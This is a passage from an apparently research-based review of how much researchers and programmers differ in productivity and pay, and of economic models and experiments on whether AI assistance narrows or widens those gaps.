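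Jørgensen's variance between programmers is 0.22, so σ for the lasting differences that remain once good and bad days average out is √0.22, or 0.47. This means a programmer at the 99th percentile would be about three times as fast as the median. Sinatra and colleagues' model gives a very similar ratio, 2.9, for lasting differences in the impact of physicists' papers. The agreement could be a coincidence, since speed on exercises and citations per paper have little in common. The variance due to luck is much smaller for the programming exercises, at 0.13 compared with 0.93 for the physicists' papers.

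Nichols warns that a manager who picks the winner of one test is relying partly on chance. By Jørgensen's figures, however, the differences between programmers' averages over ten tests would be about 94% lasting and 6% noise, so ten afternoons of testing would be enough to find most of the fast programmers.

Nichols advises employers to hire capable people and stop looking for the top 5%. The exercises support that advice only for similar work. Participants received the specification and, where necessary, the algorithm, and there is a limit to how quickly anyone can type in a known solution. The exercises couldn't show who would have found a better algorithm or noticed that nobody needed the program. Nichols accepts that a rare developer may solve problems that others can't.

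Records from ordinary work suggest a wider gap. Jørgensen cites a study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The top quarter completed 77% of the tasks, ten times as many per head as everyone else, and one person completed 8.3%. Part of that gap exists because not everybody worked on the software full time. In Jørgensen's own data, from four groups of developers and 21 tasks, the top fifth were on average 2.8 times as productive as the rest.

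Jørgensen also tested whether early advantages grow over time, as the Matthew effect would predict. If they did, experienced programmers would differ from each other more than beginners do. The spread was about the same in both groups, which suggests lasting differences in skill or motivation. As with the publication data, the shape of the distribution was unclear. A lognormal fit best for ten tasks and a power law with an exponential cutoff for another ten.

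### Timed tests of machine-learning work

Research engineering for AI is less routine than the course exercises, and the main timed test of it is METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024. METR designed it to compare AI agents with people, but the human results are useful by themselves. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, each at one of seven machine-learning tasks. METR scaled the scores so that the starting code scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1. About 18% of the attempts scored 0, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

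So in one working day, some experts made no progress and others matched a solution that METR considered strong. These scores can't be turned into a meaningful ratio, because a score of 1 isn't twice as good as 0.5 in any sense that matters to a laboratory, and the reference score can't be expressed as a multiple of zero. Most of the experts also made only one attempt, so we can't tell from the results whether the high scorers were more able, had a good day or drew a task that suited them.

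The tasks are also much smaller than the work done at a leading AI company. According to Epoch AI, the tasks leave out, for example, projects with millions of lines of code, unclear measures of success and a lot of coordination between people. Someone who is average at an eight-hour task could be excellent at deciding what a team should work on for the next six months.

### Why a small edge can bring enormous pay

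Companies judge researchers' value when they set salaries, and AI salaries vary enormously. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates ranging from about $50,000 a year for postdocs to more than $30 million for the most sought-after researchers, about 600 times as much. Within leading companies, the stars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars. The estimates come from several kinds of source, including official statistics for postdocs and news reports for the stars.

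A 600-fold gap in pay doesn't require anything like a 600-fold gap in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in 1981, in his account of the superstar effect. The effect arises only if one person's work can reach a large market and buyers can't make up for lower quality by buying more.

The first condition explains why actors' pay is more unequal than truck drivers'. A film can reach any number of viewers, while a driver can drive only one truck at a time. In American labour statistics cited by Epoch AI, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, and a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median driver. AI research resembles film in that one improvement to a model reaches all its users.

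Epoch AI illustrates the second condition with a laboratory that has enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. The superstar is 1.5 times as good by this measure, but nobody else can supply the third insight.

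Suppose each insight is worth two cents a year per user and a very good researcher earns $1 million. With a billion users, the third insight is worth $20 million a year. If several companies need it, they could bid the superstar's pay up to $21 million, so the superstar would earn 21 times as much as the very good researcher while producing 1.5 times as many insights. With only 10 million users, the third insight would be worth $200,000, and the superstar could earn at most 1.2 times as much, even though both researchers' abilities are unchanged.

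Without the second condition, another very good researcher could find the missing insight, and no company would pay an extra $20 million for it. The example depends heavily on very good researchers all finding the same two insights. If each instead found a random two of the ten, a pair would find an average of 3.6 between them, more than the superstar.

A version of the example works without this assumption. Suppose researchers differ in how well they choose experiments, so that three in ten of the superstar's experiments produce an insight, compared with two in ten for very good researchers. A laboratory relying on very good researchers would need fifteen experiments instead of ten to get three insights, and hiring more of them wouldn't increase the number of experiments it could run. The superstar is then worth as much as the computing power for five large experiments, which may be a great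 deal.

Other things raise top pay too. A senior researcher knows the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, so a company that hires one is partly buying information. Many of the best-paid people also manage teams. If companies believe they are competing for an enormous prize, a slightly better chance of winning it can justify a huge salary. This is one explanation for the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to OpenAI researchers. Epoch AI adds that the companies may misjudge how much researcher quality matters.

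Pay at the lower end of the scale is also a poor measure of ability. A postdoc who moves to a leading AI company can earn many times more within a month without becoming a better researcher. Differences in pay are probably larger than differences in output at AI companies, but they were smaller in the laboratories Shockley studied, so no fixed rule converts one into the other.

High pay shows that employers believe they can identify people whose contribution several cheaper hires couldn't replace. But we can't infer from pay whether those people are 1.5 times or 50 times as good as their colleagues. The difference matters to forecasters because copying a top researcher in software would speed up research much more if that researcher were 50 times as good.

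### Estimates of research judgement

Forecasters have therefore tried to estimate the difference directly. They focus mostly on research judgement, often called research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, estimated that the best researchers at a leading company have about three times the research judgement of the median researcher there.

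The same group's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), defines the quantity more precisely as the ratio of top to median researchers' value per selected experiment. This definition excludes differences in coding speed and in the number of experiments people get to run. In Epoch AI's example, where the superstar chooses the experiments, the ratio would be 1.5.

The group's working figure is about 3.7 for someone three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best person in a thousand. Between the median and the top, the model treats judgement as approximately exponential:

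value per experiment = 3.7^(z/3)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the median and the median researcher's value is 1. Each standard deviation multiplies value by about 1.55, so someone at the 90th percentile gets 1.75 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. This is a lognormal distribution with σ of about 0.44, close to the 0.47 for lasting differences in programming speed.

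The AI Futures Project used a survey of 12 people to check whether researchers' value grows exponentially. The answers allow comparisons of the top researchers with both the median and the 90th percentile. If the formula is right, value should grow by the same factor per standard deviation in both comparisons. If the top researchers were outliers even by this formula, value would grow faster from the 90th percentile to the top.

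The best of 1,000 researchers is usually more standard deviations above the median than the best of 100, so the project did the calculation for both group sizes. It divided the growth per standard deviation over the upper stretch by the same figure for the whole range. The median ratio was 1.01 for a group of 1,000 and 0.95 for a group of 100. Both are close to 1, so the respondents didn't see an extra jump at the very top.

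Twelve opinions are weak evidence, as the project acknowledges. The respondents could not observe what a median researcher would have achieved with a star's computing budget and colleagues, and they may have remembered a star's successful experiments better than the failed ones. Pay and reputation, which already make the question hard, may also have influenced their answers. The survey is more useful for checking the formula's shape than for measuring the gap, and the project says many of the model's other inputs are intuitive guesses too.

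A ratio of value per experiment also leaves out part of what the best researchers do. Someone who sets a laboratory's direction affects the value of everyone else's experiments. If that person steers 200 colleagues away from a dead end, comparing two individuals' experiments captures little of the benefit, and averaging over the whole staff would give it far too little weight.

### Hiring only from the top

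Most of these estimates compare the best with the median, so the ratio depends on which group's median is used. Leading AI companies hire selectively. Suppose ability across a field is lognormal with σ = 1, and a company hires only from the top 1%. Someone at the 99th percentile of the whole field is about 10 times as productive as the field's median. Within the company, that ratio is only 3.1, because the company's median is already far above the field's.

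How much inequality narrows among people hired from the top depends on the shape of the distribution. In a power law with α = 2, someone at the 99th percentile produces 7.1 times the median, and this ratio is the same within the top 1% as in the whole field, so a company that hired only from the top would be just as unequal as the field. The dispute over whether productivity follows a lognormal or a power law therefore matters a lot inside an elite laboratory, though it makes little difference over most of the range.

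Because of selection, a small gap within a company can also imply a much larger one across the field. If the company in the lognormal example has 1,000 researchers and its best is three times as good as its median, as in *AI 2027*, σ for the whole field is about 0.65. The best person in a thousand across the field would then be more than seven times as good as the field's median. A forecaster who says "threefold" about the company could therefore agree completely with one who says "sevenfold" about the field.

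Real employers don't know applicants' lasting speed exactly. Jørgensen's variances imply that if an employer hired the fastest 1% on one of Nichols's programs, the standard deviation of lasting log speed among the recruits would be about two thirds of that among the applicants. If the employer knew lasting speed perfectly, it would be about a third. AI companies see more than an afternoon's work before they hire a researcher, but they also have to judge something harder to observe than speed.

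In Jørgensen's data, productivity gaps among selected developers range from narrow to wide. Only 15 of 100 developers produced acceptable work on one difficult programming task. Among those 15, the 90th percentile was 1.26 times as productive as the 10th, compared with about 2.7 times on each of the easier tasks. Another 16 developers, whom Jørgensen and a colleague had chosen for their good records and a successful trial task, took an average of 41 hours to build a small web application. In that group, the 90th percentile was 3.8 times as productive as the 10th, one of the wider gaps in the data, which Jørgensen attributes to the project's complexity.

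AI research is more like the web application than the short task, and considerably more open-ended than either. Even carefully hired researchers may therefore differ greatly in how well they do the work that matters most. Laboratories can widen these differences by giving their best researchers more computing power for experiments, so that two people with similar judgement end up with very different results.

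Selective hiring also changes who the median researcher is. If a company hires only from the top 1% of the field, its median researcher is at the field's 99.5th percentile. An AI tool that brought everyone below the 95th percentile up to it would greatly improve most research groups, but it wouldn't help anyone at this company, because even its weakest researcher is already above the 95th percentile.

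## Economic theory: when assistance narrows a gap and when it widens it

Research involves more than one task, and AI may be excellent at writing code but poor at choosing experiments. Economists have built several models of how this unevenness affects gaps in output, and two of the main ones predict that AI will first narrow the gaps and later widen them. Those predictions are for gaps measured in units of output, and the later widening may not occur if the gaps are measured in percentages.

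### A tool that is good at one task

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, start from a job with two tasks. Workers hand a task to AI only if AI does it better than they would. If AI can do the first task but not the second, then in the simplest case

output = √(max(L₁, A) × L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are a worker's skills at the two tasks and A is AI's skill at the first.

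Suppose the tasks are coding and choosing experiments. A strong researcher has a skill of 4 at both and a weak one has a skill of 1 at both, so they produce 4 units and 1 unit. An AI with a coding skill of 4 doesn't help the strong researcher but doubles the weak one's output, so the gap falls from 3 units to 2. Once the AI's coding skill reaches 16, both researchers use it. The strong one then produces 8 units and the weak one 4, and the gap of 4 units is wider than it was without AI.

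The ratio between them falls from 4 to 2 and then stays at 2, so AI has permanently narrowed the proportional gap. The ratio rises again only if good coding is a poorer substitute for good choices than this formula implies. If output is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which stays low when either skill is low, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5 and then climbs back towards 4 as AI's coding improves, because coding no longer limits anyone's output and only the fourfold difference in choosing experiments remains.

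In these examples the better coder is also better at choosing experiments. Suppose instead that a programmer has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at choosing experiments, while a scientist has a skill of 1 at coding and 4 at choosing experiments. The programmer produces 3 units and the scientist produces 2. An AI with a coding skill of 4 leaves the programmer at 3 and raises the scientist to 4. The scientist now produces more, but the gap is still one unit, so a study that measured only the spread of output would find no effect. An AI that instead chose experiments with a skill of 4 would raise the programmer to 6 and leave the scientist at 2.

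Whether AI narrows a gap therefore depends on how workers' skills are correlated. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematical and verbal scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, among 1,618 Americans. They suggest that such positive correlations help explain why AI narrowed the gap in seven of the ten experiments they list, since the AI in those experiments was mostly better than the weakest workers and worse than the best.

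Inside a selective company, the correlation between skills may be negative. If everyone a laboratory hires is about equally productive overall, anyone there who is unusually good at coding must be worse at something else. When firms in the model sort people perfectly by output, the correlation within each firm is −exp(−σ²(1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation in the whole population and σ is the spread of log skill. With σ = 1 and r = 0.6, that is −0.82. Real firms sort people much less precisely, but a tool that narrows gaps in a broad sample of programmers could still widen them, or change how people rank, in an elite laboratory.

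### Cheap execution and scarce judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, treat work as a series of improvements. At each step a person may spot something to improve and then puts effort into carrying it out. The process ends when they can't see anything else to improve. Under some assumptions about the cost of effort and its effect on success, the value of a person's work is

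V = γ₀/(1 − δγ) × (α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s)

Here γ₀ is the chance of spotting a first improvement, γ is the chance of spotting each later one, and δ discounts later improvements. The person's skill at implementation is s, a successful improvement is worth up to Δ, α is the chance of realising that value, and θ is the quality of the tool.

The tool adds θ/s, which is larger for less skilled people. If α²Δ²/4 is 1, each opportunity without the tool is worth 1 to a person with s = 1 and 0.5 to a person with s = 0.5, after subtracting the cost of effort. A tool with θ = 0.25 raises these values to 1.25 and 1.

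The first factor in the formula multiplies the rest and is very sensitive to γ. If γ₀ = γ and there is no discounting, someone who spots the next improvement 80% of the time has a multiplier of 4, and someone who does so 90% of the time has a multiplier of 9. Suppose the less skilled implementer is at 90% and the better one is at 80%. The tool then raises the less skilled implementer's value from 4.5 to 9 and the better one's from 4 to 5, so the person who gains most is the one who had plenty of good ideas but was slow to carry them out.

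Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality can follow a U shape as tools improve. It falls while the tool makes up for poor implementation, then rises as the tool magnifies differences in spotting opportunities. If people differ only in judgement, inequality rises from the start. But the paper measures inequality mainly by variance, which depends on units. In the example, two equally skilled implementers with multipliers of 4 and 9 both gain 25% from the tool, so the variance rises but the ratio between them doesn't change.

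The paper also derives a U shape for people who differ only in implementation skill, which seems to be an artefact of the algebra. The formula holds only while everyone still puts in some effort. Beyond that point it implies negative effort and eventually ranks less skilled people above more skilled ones. If effort can't fall below zero, the gap due to implementation skill disappears and does not return, so any later widening has to come from judgement.

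Much the same logic applies to whole laboratories. In Fourie (2026), *AI and the Research Team*, a laboratory's output is C^(1−β)X^β, where C is the leader's judgement, X is the amount of execution (coding, data collection and so on) and β sets how much execution matters. When execution gets cheaper, every laboratory does more of it. With β = 0.6, halving its cost multiplies every laboratory's output by 2.8, so the absolute gap between laboratories with better and worse leaders widens while the percentage gap stays the same.

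Junior staff may do less well. In research that AI could carry out entirely, teams first grow, because the laboratory takes on more work, and then shrink once AI does about 93% of the tasks (assuming AI costs a tenth as much as a person per task). Fourie found no detectable effect on team size up to the end of 2025, but few researchers were using coding agents by then.

Fourie assumes that judgement comes from people. Agrawal and colleagues consider full automation but assume that a machine spots at most as many opportunities as a person would. If a person's γ is 0.9 and the machine's is 0.81, the person's multiplier is 9 and the machine's is 4.3. A machine with a γ of 0.95 would have a multiplier of 19. A small error in estimating AI's research judgement, in either direction, could therefore make a forecast badly wrong.

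### Assistant or colleague

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, look at people who work together in firms. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve unaided. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems and pass on those they can't solve. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who help them. Each request takes a fraction h of a solver's time, so the number of workers n that one solver can support satisfies

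h × n × (1 − z) = 1

where z is the workers' knowledge. If h = 1/2, a solver can support four workers who solve half their problems, or ten who solve 80%.

The model treats AI as a plentiful supply of identical agents with knowledge z_AI. An agent working alone would produce z_AI, so hiring one costs z_AI. A person with knowledge z who supervises n agents earns n × (z − z_AI).

With h = 1/2 and z_AI = 0.8, someone who can solve 97% of problems earns 1.7 by supervising agents, and someone who can solve 99% earns 1.9. A 2% lead in knowledge becomes a 12% lead in pay, much as in Rosen's superstar effect. If AI improves to 0.9, each supervisor can handle twice as many agents but adds less to the work of each. Both people then earn less than before, 1.4 and 1.8, but the lead in pay grows to 29%.

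Whether the least knowledgeable people gain depends on how AI compares with the people already in the firm. If AI is about as able as the workers, the best solvers switch to supervising AI, and the remaining workers rely on less knowledgeable help. The least knowledgeable people then lose unless AI is above a certain level within the workers' range. If AI is as able as the solvers, it can help the least knowledgeable with problems they would otherwise fail to solve, and the least and most knowledgeable people both gain. Anyone whose knowledge exactly equals AI's always loses, because AI is a perfect substitute for them.

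The results also change if AI can only give advice. Spare copies then have no other use, so their price falls to zero. With h = 1/2 and z_AI = 0.85, a person who can't solve any problems alone earns 0.85 with an AI that only advises. The same person earns 0.425 if AI can also work independently, because the firm then has to pay for the AI. Total output is higher with independent AI, and the most knowledgeable people generally do better because it takes over routine work instead of competing with them as an adviser.

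Ide and Talamàs argue that this reconciles studies in which AI assistants mainly helped weaker workers with signs that employers want fewer junior staff. The explanation is plausible, but the model treats knowledge as a single scale and leaves out wrong answers that look right. In the model, the most knowledgeable people also gain only while AI can't solve every problem, and they would be worse off if it could. If AI agents outnumbered the available opportunities, everyone less knowledgeable than AI would be out of work.

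Ide and Talamàs note that the same AI could match the workers in a rich country and the solvers in a poorer one. The same should be true of laboratories. An AI that answers a small university group's hardest programming questions may only do the work of a junior engineer at a leading AI company.

### The tasks left over

When AI does a task entirely by itself, researchers' skill at that task no longer matters, and their skill at the remaining tasks matters more. Jones (2025) shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the remaining tasks can also hold back the whole field, however good AI becomes at the others. But Jones assumes that all researchers are equally productive, so the model can't show which of them gain.

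In their chapter *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) write scientific productivity as the product of productivity in four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They use two models from a companion paper, *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, to work out who benefits from AI assistance.

The first model divides scientists into those who know how to use AI and those who don't. As AI becomes useful for more tasks, the experts take over work from the others and their relative wages rise. A larger share of experts increases the total gain and limits the rise in inequality. Training more scientists to use AI would therefore help on both counts, unlike some other ways of reducing inequality.

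In the second model, everyone has AI, but people differ in their other skills. AI "opens" a task if it lets people without narrow expertise do it, and "closes" one if only specialists can use it well. Productivity depends on the geometric mean of staffing across tasks, which drops sharply when hardly anyone does one of them. If a laboratory spreads 100 people evenly over four tasks, the geometric mean is 25. If it assigns 40, 40, 19 and 1, the geometric mean is about 13. Wage inequality depends on how much people crowd into a few tasks, so productivity and inequality can rise together or move in opposite directions.

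For machine learning, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect AI to speed up design and testing the most, since researchers can test an idea by running code. They expect people to still decide which questions matter and whether an apparent improvement is real, because they assume human judgement will remain indispensable for roughly the next ten years. They also expect slow progress in theoretical fields. Mathematics already fits this prediction poorly, since according to Fourie, a public list recorded dozens of open mathematical problems that AI had fully resolved by mid-2026.

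### When choosing well is worth anything

Good judgement helps in choosing which ideas to try only if the results of past attempts help predict the results of new ones. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* describes innovation as a search over a landscape of possible ideas, whose payoffs nobody knows until someone tries them. On a random landscape, each payoff is independent of the others, so intelligence helps only with remembering what people have already tried. On a rugged landscape, similar ideas have similar payoffs, and fairly simple extrapolation is enough. On a regular landscape, a deeper structure links distant ideas, so a better mind or model can predict which untested ones will work.

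Suppose 10 of 1,000 ideas would work and a laboratory can test 10. If it picks at random, it has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that works. Correctly ruling out 900 of the failures first would raise the chance to about 67%, but nobody can do that when success is random, however brilliant they are. Testing 100 randomly picked ideas instead of 10 would raise the chance to about 65%, whether or not success is predictable. Where success is random, AI therefore helps by making tests cheaper, and the gains go to whoever can run the most tests.

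Cunningham gives plant breeding by simple selection as an example of a random landscape, and protein folding as an example of a regular one. AI research probably lies somewhere between the two. Physics seems to as well, since in the careers that Sinatra and colleagues studied, luck explained most of the variation between papers, but some physicists did consistently better than others.

Structure makes good selection valuable, but who benefits from AI depends on how it helps. If AI learns the structure and anyone can consult it, a star researcher's intuition about the field is no longer scarce, whereas the star gains most if AI only makes it easier to test what people already suspect.

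Protein folding also shows how far better prediction can advance a field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, predicts proteins' shapes from their chemical sequences. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Predicting a protein's shape is only one step in making a drug, and Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early-stage drug development had moved towards those proteins.

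### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

If AI mainly supplies missing skills, the least skilled people should gain most on tasks where AI is better than they are but worse than the most skilled. If it mainly makes execution easier, gains should depend on judgement, and a coding test taken beforehand would be a poor predictor of who benefits. The same tool could then narrow gaps when an experimenter assigns the task and widen them when people choose their own projects.

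Most experiments assign participants a task. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments compare people doing the same thing, so they reveal little about gaps between junior and senior staff, who usually do different work. They also mostly test AI as an assistant rather than a replacement.

Repeating one experiment with successive models would test the predictions about capability. In the 2026 version of Benzell and Myers's paper, inequality first falls and then rises as AI improves in many of the cases they study. When skills go together, inequality starts to rise when the best people begin handing the task to AI, which an experimenter can observe directly. Ide and Talamàs predict that the benefits will shift towards the most skilled people even without an increase in AI's ability, if it moves from giving advice to working independently.

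The effect of AI assistance on the gap between researchers should also depend on how much its answers need checking. Suppose 70% of AI's answers are right, and a researcher gains 10 by acting on a right answer and loses 20 by acting on a wrong one. Someone who accepts every answer gains an average of 1 per answer. Someone who catches 90% of the errors and rejects no right answers gains 6.4. If AI becomes 95% reliable, the two gain 8.5 and 9.4, so skill at checking matters much less.

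Gaps should therefore widen most where errors are common, harmful and hard to spot, and narrow again as AI becomes more reliable. A programmer whose code has to pass a thorough set of automatic tests needs little skill at checking, but a researcher who believes a plausible but wrong explanation of an experiment may spend the next month on experiments that can't work.

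## Experiments in which weaker performers gained most

In most experiments with AI assistance so far, the people who were worst at a task without AI gained the most from it. These experiments mainly cover customer support, business writing, consulting and programming, and most of their tasks are short and have clear instructions. A few other experiments, mostly on more open-ended work, found the opposite.

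### Customer support

The best-known result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software to small firms. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by online chat. An AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, suggested replies that they could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the top performers.

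Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with the tool, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by averaging agents' ranks on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction from before they got the tool. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

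The rollout was staggered, not randomised. Only two people could train agents to use the tool, so agents started at different times, and managers decided who went first. Before the rollout, agents who later got the tool resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how each agent's output changed, and used agents without the tool to allow for changes that affected everyone. This removes fixed differences between agents, but managers might still have picked people who were about to improve. To check, they replaced each agent's start date with the date when anyone on the agent's team first got access. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour, so favouritism probably didn't create the result.

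Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a randomised test of an AI assistant for customer-service agents for four weeks in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who handled refunds, exchanges and delivery problems by chat. Of these, 2,895 chosen at random got the assistant, which was based on Alibaba's Qwen models and suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Agents with the assistant identified customers' problems 7.9% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

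Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the test.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Share of chats in which they used AI | Estimated effect of access on rating | Average rating of agents with access, before and during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | 2.18, 2.98 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | 2.88, 3.15 |
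| Middle | 21.9% | +0.08 | 3.27, 3.41 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.02 | 3.64, 3.67 |
| Strongest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | 4.01, 3.85 |

The strongest agents also had slightly more customers come back with the same problem. Agents handle several chats at once, and the strongest seem to have spent more time in their other chats when they used AI, which slowed their replies. But the estimates for the weakest and strongest fifths are probably exaggerated because of a statistical problem explained below.

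### Writing, consulting and programming

Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used an early version of ChatGPT. In it, 444 college-educated professionals did two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. According to the summary in Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut time by about 0.83 standard deviations. People who had done worse on the first task gained more.

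Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and published the final version of their study in 2026. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Quality rose by about 43% for consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test and by about 17% for those in the upper half. The gap in points probably didn't widen, because the upper half would have had to start with scores about two and a half times as high, which is unlikely at a firm that hires so selectively.

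*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combines three field experiments that gave some of 4,867 software developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Cruces and colleagues report that developers with access completed 26% more tasks on average, and that less experienced developers gained more. But experience is only a rough guide to ability, since a first-year developer may already be the best programmer on the team.

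All of these studies compare people in the same occupation, often at the same company. Cruces and colleagues studied a wider range of people, recruiting 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. They classed 520 as less educated (they had finished high school but less than half of any further degree) and the other 654 as more educated. Everyone read a short business report and answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

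Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, reducing the gap to 0.14. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. AI didn't narrow the gap in time, saving the more educated about a minute and a half and the less educated about one minute. An AI model graded the answers, but its marks correlated above 0.9 with those of two students who graded a sample without knowing who had used AI.

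### Why the weaker gain more

The simplest reason weaker performers gained most is that people can copy a good answer they couldn't have produced. The customer-support tool had learned from the top performers' chats, so it gave weaker agents a version of what their best colleagues would have written. After the rollout, less skilled agents' messages became more like skilled agents' messages. The top performers gained less because the tool gave them something close to their own advice. In Argentina, 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted its full text into their answer, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so.

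A ceiling on scores can also narrow the measured gap. Suppose the maximum score is 10, and a weak writer scores 4 and a strong one 8. If AI improves both writers' work by 4 points, the weak writer reaches 8, but the strong one can't score more than 10. The measured gap falls from 4 points to 2, even though AI helped both equally. Cruces and colleagues checked for this and found that only 13% of less educated and 21% of more educated participants with AI scored between 9.75 and 10. A ceiling may have contributed a little to the narrowing in Argentina, but it can't explain most of it. Nor can it explain why the strongest agents at Alibaba got worse ratings, since they started at 4.0 out of 5.

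A third possibility is that strong workers use AI less. At Alibaba, the estimates imply that the weakest fifth would have gained about 0.4 points instead of 0.8 if they had used AI as rarely as the strongest fifth did. But the strongest agents wouldn't have gained by using it more, because the estimated effect of each use was negative for them. Their low use seems to have limited the damage. In Argentina, more educated people were slightly more likely to use the assistant (86% compared with 81%), and the gap still narrowed. Low use by strong workers is part of the explanation in some workplaces, but the gap can narrow without it.

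The more educated participants in Argentina sent about as many messages as the less educated, but they gave more specific instructions and more often combined the AI's text with their own. This may be why AI didn't completely close the gap between the two groups.

### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call the usual rebound after an unusually bad score, and the drop after an unusually good one, regression to the mean. If r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences, then on average

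second score = mean + r × (first score − mean)

In Jørgensen's data on programmers, r was about 0.6 for a single program. If a test has that r and a mean score of 50, people who score 30 the first time will average 38 the second time, and people who score 70 will average 62, without any help.

If everyone now gets a tool that adds 10 points, the low scorers go from 30 to 48, a gain of 60%, while the high scorers go from 70 to 72, a gain of 3%. The tool helped everyone equally, but these gains make it seem to do almost nothing for high scorers. A control group makes the equal effect visible, because without the tool low scorers average 38 and high scorers average 62, both 10 points lower than with it.

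The consulting figures of 43% and 17% are gains over the consultants' own scores on the initial test, so some of the difference between the two halves may be regression to the mean.

Alibaba's experiment had a control group, but the results for each fifth of agents still look doubtful. Subtracting the estimated effects in the table from the actual changes in ratings gives a rough estimate that, without AI, the weakest agents' ratings would have stayed about the same and the strongest agents' would have risen by about 0.1. Regression to the mean should have raised the weakest agents' ratings and lowered the strongest agents'. The likely cause of the discrepancy is that the regression Ni and colleagues report allows for daily changes common to all agents, but not for a different change in each fifth. If so, the estimated effect of AI on the weakest agents would include their natural rebound.

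The rebound could be fairly large. Agents had received an average of about 37 ratings each before the test, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8. Luck alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points, and by more for agents with few ratings. The weakest fifth may well have gained most, but they probably gained less than 0.8 points. The average effects for all agents avoid this problem because they don't depend on sorting agents by their earlier ratings.

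Another way to avoid regression to the mean is to sort people by something that doesn't vary from day to day. Cruces and colleagues sorted them by education, and the studies of customer support and programming both include comparisons by experience. The narrowing in these comparisons is therefore better evidence than a large percentage gain among people who did badly on one test.

### Whether the gains last without AI

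The gap between weaker and stronger workers should stay narrower after they lose access to AI if the weaker workers learned from it, and reopen if they only passed on its answers.

The customer-support tool sometimes failed unexpectedly, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues test whether agents had learned from using it. During these outages, agents still resolved more problems than they had before they got the tool, and the improvement was largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely. The agents had apparently learned from the tool, perhaps because the same kinds of problem kept coming up.

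In Argentina, participants then answered a few more questions about the same business problem without AI. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, a small fraction of their 1.24 gain while using it, and the more educated group still did better. The improvement came entirely from a question about the root cause of the problem, which many participants had just seen the AI answer. This shows that they remembered the explanation, but not that they could diagnose a different business's problem.

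Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

Anthropic, where the research took place, gives average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill needed to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. The harm to learning wasn't confined to beginners,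 since the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

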